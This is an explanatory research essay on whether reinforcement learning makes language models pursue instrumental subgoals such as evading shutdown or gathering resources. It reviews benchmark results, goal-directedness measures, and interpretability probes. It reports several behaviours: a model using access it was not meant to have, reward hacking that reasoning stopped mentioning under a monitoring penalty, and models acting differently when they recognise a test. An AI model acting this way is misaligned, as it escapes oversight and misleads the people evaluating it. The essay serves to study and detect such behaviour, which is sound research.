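If training on final rewards tends to produce convergent goals, signs of them might increase during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for such an increase in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released saved copies from throughout its training. The model learned first from worked examples (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and then through reinforcement learning, with rewards from programs that check answers.

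Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these copies the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that He and colleagues built in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The prompts cover six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception and strategically appearing aligned. In one prompt, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and has to describe any steps that people might not notice right away. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses as a check.

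| Stage | Responses counted, out of 76 | Rate | 95% interval | Judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% | 75.0% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 24–45% | 65.8% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% | 55.3% |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% | 61.8% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13–32% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% | 88.2% |

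Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a fall. But DPO produced most of the rise, taking the rate from 25.0% to 38.2% before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is only six responses above that level, and the rates at the nearest saved copies on either side are much lower, so the peak may be noise. The fall is larger, from 29 responses to 9 over the whole of reinforcement learning.

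For the comparison between SFT and the final model, the paper's abstract gives p-values of 0.015 for a paired t-test and 0.03 for a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, while its main text gives 0.009 and 0.02. The reduction is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold with any of these values. A preliminary test of the 32-billion-parameter version also found a drop, from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% in the final model, but did not include any versions saved between those two stages.

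The second judge, Gemini, offers less support than it seems to. Its average agreement with GPT-4o was 68.75%, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate. At most stages, the agreement rate is almost exactly 100% minus the share of responses that GPT-4o counted as instrumental. For example, agreement was 75.0% when GPT-4o counted 25.0%, and 88.2% when it counted 11.8%. This would be expected if Gemini counted almost no responses as instrumental at any stage. Agreement would then rise at the end simply because GPT-4o was counting fewer. The whole trajectory therefore appears to depend on GPT-4o's standard alone.

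Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length before it answers. If reinforcement learning made that reasoning longer, more of the later responses may have been cut off before the model reached its plan, giving the judge less to flag.

Even if the fall is real, it isn't strong evidence against the convergence argument. That argument applies only when subgoals such as gaining money, gaining influence or staying in operation help a model earn reward, and they help little with checkable problems in mathematics and programming. The prompts also measure what a model writes about an imagined situation, not what it does over a long task with real tools. The result is better evidence against the simpler claim that any reinforcement learning on final rewards pushes a model to seek power.

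Tasks that do reward power may have a different effect. Ngo and colleagues cite a study of text-based social games in which the language models trained to maximise their scores took the most power-seeking actions. They also cite OpenAI's report that its o1 model, during a test, used access it was not meant to have in order to complete its task. Neither case shows whether the models had a general tendency to seek power or only chose a subgoal that suited the task. To find out, developers could train one copy of a model on long business tasks where extra resources raise the final reward and another on the same tasks with a fixed budget, then compare how often each copy seeks resources in new environments where extra resources don't help.

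## How to detect subgoal choice and instrumental reasoning

Checking whether an agent still gathers resources when they don't help resembles a psychology test called *instrumental devaluation*, which Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) mention in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then lets it eat until it is full. If the rat stops pressing the lever, it was doing so for the food, but if it continues, it has formed a habit. Tests of subgoal choice similarly change one part of a task to see whether the agent still takes its usual intermediate step.

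### Four changes to the locked room

Suppose an agent has learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and collect the prize behind it. An experimenter can make the key useless by opening the door, or block the usual path to the key with a wall. The experimenter can also provide a quicker way to open the door by placing a lever nearby and describing it in the instructions. To change the final goal, the experimenter can ask for a lamp on the near side of the locked door instead of the prize.

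The table shows how to expect the three agents that looked the same in training to behave. The agent that takes the key because the door won't open without it appears in two versions, one that follows a fixed rule for locked doors and one that plans from its goal.

| Change | Memorised route | Rule for locked doors | Plans from the goal | Keys for their own sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door already open | Takes the key | Skips the key | Skips the key | Takes the key |
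| Wall across the usual path | Gets stuck | Finds another way to the key | Finds another way to the key | Finds another way to the key |
| Lever opens the door | Takes the key | Takes the key | Pulls the lever | Takes the key |
| Lamp replaces the prize | Takes the key | Takes the key | Goes straight to the lamp | Takes the key |

The tests with the open door, the wall and the lever are enough to tell all four agents apart. The lever test works only if training never included a lever, because otherwise the agent could have learned a rule for levers too. The key should also lie well off the direct route, so that fetching it unnecessarily makes the agent's route longer.

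### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter runs 100 trials with the door locked and 100 with it open. One agent takes the key in 95 of the locked trials and 5 of the open ones, and another takes it in 95 of each. As in the medicine-cabinet example, $D$ is the rate with the door locked, $p_1$, minus the rate with it open, $p_2$. With $n$ trials of each kind, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

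The standard error of $D$, its typical chance variation across repeated tests, is about 0.03 for both agents. The selective agent has a $D$ of 0.90 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.96), and the agent that always goes for the key has a $D$ of 0 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.06). Both agents would have scored 95% on a test with only locked doors.

Each result still has two possible explanations. The wall test would show whether the agent with a $D$ of 0 memorised a route or values keys, and the lever test would show whether the agent with a $D$ of 0.90 is following a rule or planning.

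The standard error is correct only if every trial is independent. If the experimenter uses only 20 rooms with five trials in each, and the agent always does the same thing in a given room, there are only 20 independent results of each kind, and the correct standard error is about 0.07.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports results from GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. In about 100 runs of each kind, the agent took the key every time a locked door blocked its way, and 17% of the time when there was no door. That gives a $D$ of 0.83, with a standard error of about 0.04. The agent mostly took the key because it needed it, but it sometimes went for keys it didn't need. In the grids without a door, 75% of its wrong moves led towards the key.

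In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, which also suggests a pull toward the key, provided the agent had no prior preference between the paths. The researchers suspect that the pull comes from associations learned in training, such as between keys and progress in games. A real agent can therefore be a mixture of the types in the table. These tests cover one finished model, so they can't show which stage of training taught it to be selective.

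### Measures of goal-directedness

An experimenter can measure $D$ only for a subgoal they already suspect. Some researchers have tried to measure more generally how strongly an agent pursues a goal.

Everitt and colleagues define *goal-directedness* as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve the goal it was given. They compare its results with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

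$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the model's return, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the return from random choices, and the maximum is over all policies with the model's level of ability. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.2 cm, and full use of its measuring skill should give an average of 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is $1.2/1.5$, or 0.8.

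To estimate the maximum, Everitt and colleagues test each ability separately. In the tower task, the model can measure a block any number of times, but every measurement contains random error. They first ask the model only to find the height of one block, and they record its mistakes. Then they simulate 10,000 tower choices with mistakes of that size. Other tasks involve dividing blocks into two towers of similar height and building them despite random disturbances.

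Most of the eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects a stable property of each model.

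The measuring result is the most relevant to subgoal choice. Accurate heights are useful only for building the tower, and the models knew they needed them but put too little effort into measuring. However, the method works only for tasks with parts that researchers can test separately. All the tasks used blocks, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before answering because those models often made up the environment's responses. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. If a developer has trained a model to finish quickly, taking few measurements may serve that other goal well.

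MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), asks how much better we can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues a utility function $U$, a numerical description of a goal, than by assuming that it acts at random:

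$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $D$ is a decision, $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the agent observes before making it, and $|D|$ is the number of choices. For each level of success at $U$, there is a policy $\pi'$ that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. MEG uses whichever of these policies predicts the agent best, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect to count as goal-directed.

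MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69.

MEG can compare two possible goals for the agents in the worked example. We treat taking the key as a single choice. The "prize" goal rewards the choice that leads to the prize soonest, and the "keys" goal rewards taking the key.

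| Agent | Doors in the test | MEG for the prize | MEG for keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key 95% of the time if locked, 5% if open | Half locked, half open | 0.49 | 0 |
| Takes the key 95% of the time in both | Half locked, half open | 0 | 0.49 |
| Either agent | All locked | 0.49 | 0.49 |

If every door in the test is locked, both goals predict both agents' behavior equally well. The measure can distinguish the agents only if the test includes rooms where the two goals predict different behavior.

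MEG has other limits. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable. When the goal is unknown, MEG can search a family of possible goals, but someone has to choose the family. Everitt and colleagues object that measures of this kind don't separate goal-directedness from ability. For example, a mouse with a blocked nose may go the right way only 80% of the time even though it is trying as hard as it can.

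In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a policy looks nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states. They tried it in small artificial environments and explored how it might apply to large language models.

None of these measures detects planning itself. An agent that has memorised the best route scores high on the original room, just as a planner does.

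### Finding a subgoal inside a language model

Bush and colleagues could look for plans inside their Sokoban agent because the game's rules suggested looking for the direction of the next move onto each square. But a language-model agent might have any subgoal that people can describe, and researchers don't know in advance at which words or in which layers the network represents it.

Suppose an experimenter suspects that an agent working on a company's computers has adopted the subgoal of getting an administrator's password. Training a probe to detect this subgoal requires labeled examples. If the examples with the subgoal mention passwords more often, the probe will learn to detect the word. The examples should therefore come in pairs with almost the same text, where the agent needs the password in only one. The probe should also do better than a similar probe that uses only the text, and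 it should still work when the agent needs a badge or a signature instead.

As with the Sokoban agent, the experimenter also has to edit the activity and predict the result. Removing the subgoal should make the agent skip the password but continue its other work, and random edits of the same size shouldn't have that effect.

The study of GPT-OSS-20B shows that this is still far from routine. A probe of one middle layer identified the contents of each grid square with about 70% accuracy. It placed the agent and the goal near the right squares but often missed walls. The probe was also a small neural network with millions of parameters, compared with 160 for the Sokoban probes, so it could have computed more of the answer itself.

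A simpler linear probe reached only 39.1% on medium-sized grids, where the larger probe reached 75.7%. The researchers conclude that the model stores the map in a non-linear form. But the linear probe received the model's activity and a square's coordinates as one list, and could only add their separate contributions. It would therefore rank the squares by how likely they were to hold the goal in the same order whatever the model's activity was, so a low score was likely however the model stored the map.

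Another test used probes to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the best probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time. After the reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time but was worse at predicting plans of five or more moves. Random guessing would get one move right 25% of the time and five right 0.1% of the time, but these rates are easy to beat because routes often continue in the same direction.

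Their edits were less successful. They copied in activity from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so these edits don't show where in the model a plan might be.

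Probes can still help explain the results of behavioural tests. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right on the map that the probe read from its activity. Some of these matches are due to chance, since there are only four possible moves, but others may reflect a wrong belief about the grid. Similarly, an agent that fetches a useless key may value keys, or it may wrongly believe that the door is locked.

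### Turning internal activity into text

Newer tools don't require researchers to list the concepts first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the language model under study. One turns a piece of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other produces a reconstruction of the activity from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction match the original, which is harder when the description leaves out something important.

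The descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models in the study. In one benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even when they had no access to the model's training data.

Training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true or readable, though. Both copies start with the original model's knowledge, so a description could include a plausible guess. If the activity contains "key" and "door", the tool might write that the agent wants the key to open the door, because people usually use keys that way. An experimenter could check for such guesses by comparing descriptions from rooms with locked and open doors, and testing whether they predict what the agent does next.

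Another tool, the *Jacobian lens*, shows which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It is built by measuring how small changes in internal activity affect later results, averaged over many positions in text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that groups similar activity and discards groups that give poor readings. This version was better at showing intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning. In puzzles like Countdown, such a tool could help a researcher check whether the model represents the 4 before it writes $95 + (18 - 14)$. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

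In December 2026, Anthropic was already basing some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but it did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). In subgoal research, these tools are most useful for suggesting what to test.

### What written reasoning can reveal

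Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, which can provide evidence that the action alone doesn't. For example, two agents may both pick up a key, one after writing that the door is locked and the other after writing that keys are often useful. An experimenter can edit the written reason to test whether it affects the action. If the edited text says that the door is open and the agent still fetches the key, the original reason probably didn't cause the action.

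A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can choose a subgoal without writing about it, the absence of suspicious text is weak evidence that it hasn't chosen one.

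Training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, quotes the results:

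| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the number of hacks grew in proportion to the signs of hacking, from 100 to 126. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Counting suspicious words would have shown an improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

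An experimenter who wants to use a model's written reasoning as evidence about its subgoals should not base the reward on that reasoning. For example, if training punishes a model for writing that it wants more computing power, the model may learn to stop writing this but still try to get the power.

### When the agent recognises the test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently from usual. During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and they supported these findings with other methods. Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests will miss such cases.

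Suppose an agent that values keys recognises 60% of the open-door trials as tests and leaves the key alone in those. In the other open-door trials it takes the key 95% of the time, the same rate as when the door is locked. It will then take the key in only 38% of all open-door trials, so its $D$ will be 0.57 instead of 0. The agent would look fairly selective, though it has only learned to leave the key alone when it recognises a test.

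A model has little reason to pretend when solving a puzzle about keys. It has more reason to pretend in a test of whether it resists shutdown or gathers resources, because a bad result could lead developers to retrain it. A model could also become more aware of being tested as training goes on, so it might show less resource-seeking in later tests while being no less inclined to it. This could in principle explain the fall in instrumental responses during OLMo-3's training, though there is no direct evidence that it does.

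Experimenters can make tests look more like ordinary work, for example by changing one detail in a record of a real task. They can also use internal tools to sort trials by whether the model seems to suspect a test, and compare its behaviour in the two groups. If $D$ is high only in trials where the model seems to suspect a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will act in real use.

### Comparing three kinds of training

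To find out what final rewards add, a developer could train copies of one starting model in the same environments:

- **Final reward:** the agent gets a reward only for completing the task.
- **Milestone rewards:** the agent also gets a fixed bonus for each specified step, such as picking up a key.
- **No reinforcement learning:** the model learns to predict recordings of its own early attempts, whether or not they succeeded. This makes it familiar with the environments without favouring successful behaviour.

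The copies should all train for the same length of time, and each kind should have several runs because two runs can differ by luck. In one set of runs, every door would be locked, while in the other a fifth would be open, so fetching the key would sometimes waste time. Comparing the two sets would show whether agents need practice with useless keys to learn when not to fetch them.

The developer would save each copy at about ten points in training and give every saved version the same tests, as Alparslan and colleagues did with OLMo-3. The developer could then count the answers that changed between versions. In their study, the model gave an instrumental response to 13 prompts only after supervised training, and to three only in its final version.

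The tests should include new rooms in the training environment, locked cabinets in a household described in text, and a computer system that sometimes requires a password. In each setting, the experimenter would make the subgoal useless, block the usual route, offer a new means and change the final goal. The agents would choose from numbered actions, as in the medicine-cabinet test.

The tests need many trials. With $n$ trials of each kind and rates near 50%, the difference between two copies' values of $D$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.10 for 100 trials. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 requires about 800 trials of each kind. The developer should decide in advance which saved versions to compare, since the highest of ten noisy results will often look impressive by chance.

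Giving the starting model a one-line hint, such as "check whether you need an item before you fetch it", would also help distinguish a new skill from an old one that the model uses more often after training. If the hint alone raises the starting model's $D$ to the trained model's level, the starting model could already choose subgoals well, and training mainly made it do so without being reminded.

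| Hypothesis | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Final rewards teach subgoal choice that transfers | In new environments, $D$ rises well above that of the copy without reinforcement learning, and the agent adopts new means | $D$ rises only in the training environment |
| Final rewards mostly bring out an existing skill | The hint raises the starting model's $D$ to the trained model's level | The hint makes little difference, but training makes a large one |
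| Milestone rewards turn means into ends | Agents trained with bonuses take useless keys more often than agents trained on final rewards, even when the test gives no bonus | Both kinds of agent leave useless keys alone |
| Final rewards create a general drive for resources | In new environments, agents take useless resources more often as training goes on, and more often than the copy without reinforcement learning | The rate stays flat or falls, with no sign that the agents are recognising the tests |

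Testing the last hypothesis requires the paired business tasks suggested earlier, with and without a fixed budget. If useless resource-seeking grows equally after training on each version, the cause is probably something other than the reward for gaining resources. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method that could help find that cause by measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common.

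A high $D$ in new environments could still come from a flexible set of rules. Researchers could take the agents that also passed the lever and lamp tests and look inside them for a representation of the subgoal. If editing that representation made an agent stop pursuing the key and find another way to the same goal, that would be strong evidence of planning.
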